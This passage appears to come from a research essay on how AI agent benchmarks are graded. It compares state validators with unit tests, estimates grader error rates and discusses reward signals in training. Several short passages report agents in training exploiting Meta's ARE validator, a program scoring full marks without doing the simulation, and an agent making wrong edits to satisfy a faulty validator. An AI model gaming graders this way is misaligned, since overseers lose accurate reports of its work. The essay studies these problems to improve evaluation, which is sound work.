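The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. The environment carries out requests to read data. When an agent sends a request to write data, such as a new order, a program checks the format and replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but the agent sees no explanation of it.

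The grader then uses that reply as evidence. Of the 150 tasks that involve writing, it grades 60 from the transcript alone. For the other 90 it also checks stored data, but still relies on the transcript for the write itself. No task reads the record back, and there would be no record to read. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0 to 71.33% for 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent a request with the right contents. That is probably a decent guide to what would happen in a working system. But an agent that checks its work is at a disadvantage, because it will find the record missing and may send the request again.

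Comparing final states wouldn't catch every faulty tool either. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, one tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description says the line must be active, but the code that checks this is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 1,120 reference runs that use this tool and edited them to suspend the line before adding data and resume it afterwards. The validator passed every run. When they repaired the tool, it rejected the requests to add data, and all 1,120 runs failed.

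The 1,120 is the number of runs that could be edited, and none of the original reference solutions triggers the fault. The only rate reported is for AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, where at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data don't fully match their descriptions.

### What the builders of one benchmark found

Most builders fix their graders quietly before release, but *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of grader defects. In its benchmark, ReviveBench, agents repair old scientific software or write engineering programs from a specification. The hidden graders run those programs and inspect what they produce, so they fall somewhere between test suites and state validators. Of the 28 defects in the log, 24 made a grader reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the builders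 had first blamed the model.

Two of their checks would suit any validator with numerical tolerances. One is to solve each task by the method the specification prescribes and measure the error. This exposed four tolerances that the prescribed method couldn't meet. Running the reference implementation hadn't revealed the problem, because a grader built from that implementation accepts its output.

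Auditors can also look for models that fail in the same way. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, all different from the reference, because the reference used a scale factor that was not in the specification. Such agreement only suggests that the reference is wrong. In another case, four attempts agreed with each other, but the reference was right. The program that generated the data had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, and the grading program had not.

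The worst defect was in a fluid-flow simulation task, where a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of zero, and the grader read that figure instead of calculating its own. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that scores on this task showed genuine simulation ability, although the three strongest models had written real solvers.

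Builders investigate when a strong model fails an easy task but have little reason to investigate a pass, so the repair log's count of 24 against two isn't evidence that graders are mostly too strict. The audits that planted wrong attempts, by Abrich and by Zhang and colleagues, mostly found graders that were too lenient.

### Correcting a score

If an audit supplies the right rates, one can undo their average effect on a score. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are really correct and $q$ the share that pass. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct attempts that pass, and FPR is the false positive rate. Then

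$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Take the invented grader from the beginning, which passes 95% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. If a model scores 35%, its true success rate is (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 20%. The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate, especially for weak models:

| Reported score | True rate if FPR is 15% | If FPR is 20% | If FPR is 25% |
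|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| 65% | 62.5% | 60% | 57% |

A model that scored 15% with this grader would get a negative corrected score. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the audited rates don't apply to that model. Rates measured on one set of agents may not hold for another, since different agents make different mistakes.

Few audits supply both rates. One exception is *ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's platform for simulated phone apps and its Gaia2 benchmark. The validator compares each change an agent makes with an annotated list of correct changes. It requires exact matches for details such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge the wording of messages. Meta tested the validator first on altered versions of the reference runs, then on 450 real runs that people had labelled.

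The validator agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs. It was right in 99% of the cases it passed, and it passed 95% of the correct runs. These figures imply that about a third of the runs were correct and that the validator passed only one or two of about 300 incorrect runs, a false positive rate of roughly 0.5%. A reported score of 40% would then correspond to a true success rate of about 42%.

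Meta also tried having a language model judge the whole run against all the criteria. The model passed 83% of correct runs, and the published figures imply that it passed about a third of incorrect ones. If an agent actually succeeded on 42% of runs, this judge would pass about 54%.

### Twenty attempts at one task

Repeated attempts magnify a validator's false positives, just as a large $k$ does in pass@k. If a validator passes 5% of incorrect attempts at random and an agent makes 20 independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

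$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Now suppose the same 5% arises instead because one task in 20 has a validator that passes everything. All 20 attempts at that task pass and no attempts at the other 19 tasks do, so the chance of an undeserved pass on a randomly chosen task stays at 5% however often the agent tries.

Real validators are closer to the second case, since most are ordinary programs that give the same verdict on the same state every time. The 23 airline tasks that pass an empty run will always pass it. Chance enters mainly through the agent, which may or may not happen to make a mistake that the validator misses. A language model used as a judge also adds some randomness. On MCP-Atlas, where one such judge grades every task, Zhang and colleagues submitted identical input twice and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

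### When the verdict is the reward

The same distinction matters more in reinforcement learning. If a pass earns a reward of 1, a fail earns 0, and errors are random, then a correct attempt earns the true positive rate (TPR) on average and an incorrect one earns the false positive rate (FPR). With rates of 95% and 5%, the difference is 0.9, compared with 1 for a validator that makes no errors. The reward is noisier and training may take longer, but correct work still earns a higher reward on average.

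A systematic false positive removes that difference for one mistake. The duplicate payment requests in AppWorld are fairly harmless in training, because they get no more reward than correct work. A shortcut that is easier than the real task is more dangerous, because the agent will succeed with it more often and training will make it more frequent. The false positive rate measured before training will then be out of date.

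In Meta's experiments with *ARE*, agents in training found ways to exploit the validator, so Meta added a check on whether their messages made sense overall. Meta measured the validator's low error rates on 450 labelled runs from agents attempting the benchmark, so those rates may not hold for agents in training.

A systematic false negative steers the agent away from a good method. In the worst case, the same validator also passes incorrect attempts. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models write validators for tasks in Agent-Diff's replicas of workplace services, and then changed the starting state. One task includes leaving a garden plot's status unchanged. The plot was active when the model wrote its validator, and the validator required "Active". When the plot started out dormant, the validator failed attempts that left the status alone and passed one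 that changed it.

Of 172 validators that had made no mistakes on the original starting state, only 9 made any on the new one. Ning and colleagues also showed how such mistakes can affect an agent that acts on the verdict. They saved agents' work partway through and at the end, and let a validator accept or reject it. After a rejection, the agent went back to work without being told what was wrong. In one run, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the validator still had the old team's identifier and rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the validator passed them.

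In 33 of 44 runs, the validator had made no errors in prior tests, and 32 of those runs ended with correct work accepted from both saved points. Only one of the 11 runs with a faulty validator ended that way. Ignoring the validator would have produced more correct results. When the researchers only asked agents to finish the job and preserve their work, 42 of 44 saved partway points led to a correct result, compared with 33 when the model-written validators were used.

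The direction of those validators' errors also depends on who writes them. In a comparison on tasks involving collections of records, the validators written by the smaller DeepSeek model passed 3.5% of incorrect states and 77.8% of correct ones. When the same model judged each state afresh, it passed 31.7% of incorrect states and 98.6% of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues saw similar strictness on Terminal-Bench, where the validators that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Strict validators are harder to exploit when used as a source of rewards, but they leave a lot of good work unrewarded.

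None of these 2026 audits trained a model on faulty verdicts. Ning and colleagues studied agents responding to feedback during a task, and Abrich worked out the AppWorld rewards from the published rules. The SWE-Gym experiment did train a model, but on tasks with test suites. The arithmetic behind the argument about random and systematic errors is sound, but the size of the effect for state validators is still unknown.

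### Why these aren't comparable with the rates for test suites

Dong and colleagues' 15.3% is the share of fails that were wrong, while the 19.78% that SWE-ABS found for SWE-bench Verified is a share of passes. A single grader could have both error rates, so the two figures don't show that state validators are better than unit tests. Even for one benchmark and one kind of error, the choice of denominator can change the error rate a lot. In WebArena, 21.7% of the fails that Dong and colleagues reviewed were false negatives, but according to the expert labels, WebArena failed 46% of correct attempts.

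Shares of tasks depend on how thoroughly the auditors searched, even though they look more comparable. Zhang and colleagues found weak validators on 39% of their τ²-bench tasks, and STING found confirmed gaps in the tests for 42% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed a single line from SWE-bench Verified's reference solutions, the tests caught every altered patch on the 138 tasks they kept. SWE-ABS used much more rigorous probes and found wrong patches that had passed the tests on half of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

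The tasks also differ. A τ²-bench task usually changes a few records and has one intended outcome, whereas a repair to Django can take many forms and affect code far from the bug. A lower error rate on τ²-bench might therefore reflect a better grader or just tasks that are easier to grade. Telling which would require grading the same attempts with both a state validator and unit tests, and having people check a sample of the passes as well as the fails.

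## Which errors each approach catches

A unit test and a state validator can give opposite verdicts on the same script. Suppose the task is to send Ben 100 USDT on BNB Smart Chain. USDT has 6 decimals on Ethereum but 18 on BNB Smart Chain, and a model that has mostly seen Ethereum code might write this:

```python
def pay(token, recipient, amount):
    token.transfer(recipient, amount * 10**6)
```

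The correct number of units is 100 × 10¹⁸, or 10²⁰. This script sends 10⁸, which is worth a ten-billionth of a dollar.

### The same payment through both graders

A unit test runs without a blockchain, so it needs a simulated token contract. If the person who writes the simulation also believes that USDT has 6 decimals, the test will look something like this:

```python
def test_pay():
    token = FakeUSDT(decimals=6)
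    pay(token, "Ben", 100)
    assert token.balance("Ben") == 100 * 10**6
```

The test passes, and it would pass with other amounts too, because the script and the test multiply every amount by the same wrong factor. The usual measures of a suite's quality wouldn't reveal the error either. Coverage is complete, since the test runs every line of the script. Mutation testing would even make the suite look strong, because changing the script's 6 to 18 makes the test fail, even though that change is the correct repair.

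On the fork, the script calls the real contract, and the validator compares Ben's balance before and after:

| | Units |
|---|---|
| Expected change | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Actual change | 100,000,000 |
| Largest error allowed (0.1%) | 100,000,000,000,000,000 |

The validator fails the script, but using a fork doesn't guarantee this, because the transfer succeeds and the verdict depends on the amount the validator expects. Validators in EVM-QuestBench convert the requested amount into the token's smallest units, and Yang and colleagues list the number of decimals among the settings in a task's definition. If a task's author wrongly entered 6, the validator would pass the faulty script and fail a correct one. Reading the number of decimals from the token contract on the fork is safer.

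### An invoice for exactly 1,000

Now suppose the task is to write a program that pays invoices and takes a 2% discount on any invoice of 1,000 USDT or more. The model gets the decimals right but makes a mistake at the boundary:

```python
def amount_due(invoice):
    if invoice > 1000:          # should be >=
        return invoice * 0.98
    return invoice
```

The runner puts an invoice for 600 USDT on the fork. The program pays 600 USDT, every balance is right, and the validator passes it. A unit test needs only one line to find the mistake:

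```python
assert amount_due(1000) == 980    # fails: the function returns 1000
```

A validator usually checks the result of one execution in a realistic environment, so it tends to miss mistakes that appear only with other inputs. A test suite usually runs the code on many inputs, but because its environment is artificial, it tends to miss mistakes about the real one.

Random parameters narrow this gap less than one might hope. If a fault affects a share $p$ of the possible inputs, the chance that $n$ independent runs include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. Here are two faults, with invoices drawn from the whole numbers between 1 and 2,000:

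| Fault | 1 run | 5 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount at exactly 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| A 20% discount instead of 2% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Random testing would need about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the first fault, while a person who thinks of trying the value 1,000 would catch it in one run.

The benefit is smaller still in EVM-QuestBench. The benchmark draws new values for each of its five rounds, but it also asks the model for a new script each time, so it never tests the same script on two sets of values. Many of the scripts couldn't use a second set anyway, because the model hard-codes the amount given in the instruction.

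The runner could still try the same script from several starting states, such as one with a different balance or an approval already in place. That would expose mistakes that happen to give the right answer in one state, like reading 15% as 15 BNB. It would not catch the error in the invoice program unless one of the states contained an invoice for exactly 1,000.

If a task asks for a function, a grader can also call it on the fork with 600, 1,000 and 1,400, restoring the snapshot after each call. This tests chosen inputs against the real contract but requires running the fork three times.

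### Nine kinds of error

The table compares the two approaches on other errors. M marks entries supported by at least some measurements, and R marks entries based on reasoning about how the grader works.

| Error | Unit tests | State validator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | Miss it if the simulation uses the same wrong units (R) | Catches it if the expected amount uses the real ones (R) |
| Missing prerequisite, such as an approval | Miss it if the simulation doesn't require the approval (R) | Catches it if the next step fails without it (R) |
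| Unfinished workflow | Miss it if they test each step separately (R) | Catches it if the missing step would have left a record (M) |
| Side effect | Miss it unless a test looks for that change (R) | Catches it only if the validator reads the affected data (M) |
| Faulty branch that one run doesn't enter | Catch it if a test enters the branch and checks the result (M) | Misses it (R) |
| Regression elsewhere in the code | Catch it if the suite covers that code (M) | Misses it unless the run uses that code (R) |
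| Wrong order of actions | Catch some cases if the simulation depends on order (M) | Misses it if both orders end in the same state (M) |
| Temporary harm, later undone | Miss it unless the simulation records every call (R) | Misses it if it compares only the starting and final states (R) |
| Poor maintainability | Miss it (M) | Misses it (R) |

The M entries for unfinished workflows and side effects come from the mistakes Abrich planted in AppWorld and WorkArena, including the duplicate payment requests. The M entry for validators and order comes from the τ²-bench telecom runs that added data to a suspended line and still passed. The regression entry for tests comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found that 7.8% of patches failed when they ran each project's full test suite. SWE-ABS sorted wrong patches by hand and attributed nearly half to faulty logic, so faulty branches are common enough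 to matter.

An M means that someone has observed the grader catching or missing such an error. It doesn't say how often agents make it.

### From single functions to a whole game

Networked games are a good place to measure what a realistic environment adds, because code can work on one computer and fail on another. La, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *GameEngineBench*, removed features from nine projects built with the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and had agents write them again. There are 110 tasks, and the reference solutions add a median of 389 lines. Nearly all of the 1,114 hidden tests belong to one of three levels:

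| Level | Tests | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 253 | Single functions or objects, without a game world |
| Integration | 498 | Objects in an artificial game world |
| Full session | 362 | The complete game, often with other players' copies connected to a server |

For a character's health, a unit test can check the damage calculation, and an integration test can check that damage reaches a character in the world. Only a full-session test over a network shows whether another player's copy of the game receives the new value. Full-session tests are the closest of the three to a state validator because they run the code in its real engine and read the resulting state.

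Eleven combinations of model and agent software attempted each task once. Of the 1,210 submissions, 493 passed every check below the full session, and 209 of those (42.4%) failed a full-session test. That share overstates how much full sessions add to a good test suite, because some tasks have few or no tests at the lower levels. One task's only test is a full-session test. All eleven submissions failed it, and they count among the 209 because they had no lower-level tests to fail. On tasks that also have integration tests, 269 submissions passed every check below the full session, and 69 of those (25.7%) failed in the full session.

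Without the full sessions, every score would have been 12.7 to 20.9 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have moved from fourth place to second. The verdicts look reliable. Two experts checked 195 of them against the task descriptions and upheld them all, and regrading every submission changed no verdicts.

La and colleagues also planted 567 mistakes in the reference solutions for 72 of the tasks. These are the shares that each level caught for the four most informative kinds:

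| Planted mistake | Unit | Integration | Full session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error inside one function | 32.9% | 50.7% | 42.0% |
| Inconsistency between files | 15.4% | 45.1% | 53.8% |
| Work done at the wrong time | 19.7% | 42.1% | 51.3% |
| Error in sharing state between server and players | 0% | 11.9% | 85.1% |

Integration tests caught more of the errors inside single functions than the most realistic tests did. Together, the test levels caught 550 of the 567 mistakes, with surprisingly little overlap. Judging by the published rates, only full-session tests caught 194 of these, only the lower levels caught about 270, and both caught about 90.

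Part of that division comes from the benchmark's design. Its builders tested each requirement at the lowest level where it could be fully observed, so most of the simple calculations have no full-session tests. They also used the planted mistakes to find and repair weak tests, which inflates all the rates. The zero for unit tests in the last row is more informative, because unit tests run without the server or second player needed for such an error to appear.

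### Checking a file and deploying it

Cloud infrastructure allows a more direct comparison. Developers can describe the servers, databases and networks they want in a file called a template, and the cloud provider then builds them. A program can check the template's syntax without building anything. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written templates for 153 tasks on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, by both checking their syntax and deploying them. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed during deployment.

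A syntax check has a weakness similar to that of a unit test, because it relies on written rules about AWS instead of AWS itself. But a deployment can also fail for reasons outside the template. Of the published templates that the researchers collected for the benchmark, 465 passed the syntax check, and deployment testing reduced these to 200. The researchers then had to deal with problems such as missing parameter values and dependence on resources that other templates create. A grader that treats every failed deployment as the model's mistake will produce some false negatives.

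A successful deployment is about as informative as a blockchain receipt marked as a success. It shows that AWS built something, but not necessarily what the user wanted. Zhang, Pan and colleagues report only 25.2% accuracy on user intent, which they judged by comparing resources and settings with those in the reference template. That comparison probably also rejects some valid alternatives.

Two newer studies of Terraform, another tool for infrastructure code, compare several checks on the same output without deploying it. Terraform's "validate" command checks a file's structure, and its "plan" command works out what Terraform would build. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) stresses that success at one doesn't predict success at the other. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on "validate" (85.3%), but only 73.1% of the files that passed also passed "plan". CodeLlama 13B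 got just 132 of 510 files past "validate", but 93.9% of those passed "plan". This contrast arises mostly because the "plan" percentages count only files that had passed "validate". Of all 510 files each model wrote, about 62% of GPT-5.4's passed both commands, compared with 24% of CodeLlama's.

*TerraProbe* (2026) tested a small Gemini model's repairs to security problems in 96 Terraform files. The warning disappeared in 83.3% of them, but only 39.6% of the repaired files produced a plan. The planning step ran with made-up credentials and no connection to the cloud, so a good file that needed to look something up could have failed. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that removing a warning is weak evidence of a working repair.

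Using two kinds of check doesn't help if neither tests for the error. One task in *SkillGym* (2026) is to repair a service that synchronizes payment records. The repair includes a *readiness probe*, a command that the hosting system runs to find out whether the service is working. A static check confirms that the probe has the right type but never runs its command. A live check restarts the service and adds a new payment, but it queries the service's health directly instead of using the probe. A probe of the right type with a broken command could therefore pass both checks.

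### Checking the order of events

A final state often doesn't show the order in which things happened. If a shop's policy requires Ana's consent before a payment, asking her a minute after the payment leaves the same ledger. Unit tests can check order to some extent. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests libraries that keep data between calls by making a series of calls, and checks the order of operations and the clean-up afterwards if the task specifies them. But a test of the finished code can't show what the agent did while writing it.

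Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, combine tests, state checks and a record of events. Their benchmark changes something while an agent is repairing a software project. For example, a colleague edits the same code, or the user revises the goal. The runner saves the agent's work partway through and continues from there twice, once with the change and once without. After a change, the attempt has to pass every check that applies, including these:

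| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The task is done | Tests in the final workspace |
| Other people's valid work survives | Behaviour and state of the final workspace |
| The agent looked at the new situation before editing anything | Event history |
| Recovery steps happened in the required order | Event history |
| The agent did nothing forbidden | State and event history |

In one case, based on Django, the agent has to make two opposite database changes cancel each other out. Meanwhile, a colleague adds a function that decides when such changes may be combined. The agent uses the function at first, then deletes it and writes its own comparison. All 39 original tests pass because none of them needs the colleague's function, but the check on other people's work detects that the function is missing.

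All 17 systems did worse after a change. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 67% to 25%. These scores don't show how much the event history contributes, because an attempt fails if it fails any single check.

The detailed records of 24 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol give some idea. The agent failed 20 of the 24 after the change, and in at least seven of those failures it had passed the task's own tests. Six of the seven failed a check on preserving existing behaviour or work, which mostly needs better checks of the final workspace. In the seventh, the agent edited the code without consulting the current evidence again, which only the event history could show. (It had also changed more than the task allowed.)

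Failing an attempt because the model skipped a check is harsh if the result is right. It makes sense when the check matters in itself, as with Ana's consent, or when skipping it is generally dangerous. Otherwise, it would be better to report such lapses separately, as SABENCH does with violations.

An event history also helps detect harm that the agent later undoes, like the Slack message about Ana's salary that an agent deletes. In another of the 24 cases, the user cancels a task after it has affected an outside system. The agent reverses the effect, and the system's own log marks it as "compensated" instead of deleting it.

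Blockchains automatically record every transaction. If a script sends Carol 50 USDT by mistake and her account sends it back, the USDT balances end up where they started, but both transfers remain on the fork. A validator for blockchain scripts could therefore read every transaction since the snapshot with little extra work, and it would catch the mistaken transfer as well as steps in the wrong order.

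### Code that works but nobody would merge

Some faults don't affect any result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied such faults in March 2026 by asking maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches for comparison. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

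The projects had originally accepted all of those human patches, so the 68% reflects how much such decisions vary. METR adjusts for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the tasks scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores averaged 24 points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests.

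Only some of the passing patches that maintainers rejected, about half of the total, were false positives. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, although the code worked. The models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually can. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

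Neither state validators nor unit tests evaluate how code is written, so both can miss flaws that don't affect the program's current behavior. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to send all warnings in a C++ project through one new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The project's maintainers treat this as a reason to reject the patch.

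FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, combines several methods to grade patches. It runs ordinary tests of behaviour, builds the project, checks its style, and limits which files a patch may change. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A language model judges other aspects of quality against written criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

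Lu and colleagues say that this produces 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they describe the figure as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications. They also kept the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes the figure hard to check.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at its release in October, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. A missed copy of a bug changes what the program does, so a test could find it. The lower scores therefore reflect more than maintainability, and they don't show how many patches failed on quality alone.

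### What the graders cost

Published figures on effort cover different parts of the work, so they can be compared only roughly. SWE-bench got its tests with almost no effort, because the projects' developers had already written them. Checking those tests took a lot of work, with about 5,100 individual reviews for OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified alone. By contrast, FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version.

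Validators can take less work to write if tasks share parts. In EVM-QuestBench, a new single-action task needs a definition and a validator, while a new workflow needs only a definition because it reuses the validators for its steps. Yang and colleagues don't report how many hours either takes. However, a wrong tolerance or a missing check in a shared validator affects every task that uses it.

Language models can do much of the test writing. For *CodeMidas*, agents built 5,545 training tasks with tests from existing source code. Each task's tests had to fail twice without the solution and pass four times with it, each time in a fresh container. The tasks that survived required more than 33,000 runs. Ye and colleagues then had agents attempt the tasks and a reviewing agent look for wrong verdicts. This replaces a lot of human work with computing time, but a reviewing agent may share the assumptions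 of the agent that wrote the tests.

Running a validator takes more effort than running a unit test, mainly because someone has to provide and reset the environment. For example, a failed Terraform deployment may leave half-built resources that a person has to remove. Zhang, Pan and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier Terraform benchmark relied on static checks. They used Amazon's CloudFormation instead, because it groups everything a template creates and can delete the group at once. Game sessions are slow because the grader has to compile the project first. GameEngineBench allows up to an hour to build and test each submission.

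The agent's work can cost more than grading it. In GameEngineBench, an attempt cost between $0.33 and $19.56 on average, depending on the model. Grading a saved submission again doesn't require paying for another attempt. For blockchain scripts, where restoring a snapshot is quick, running each saved script from three or four different starting states would probably be one of the cheapest improvements.
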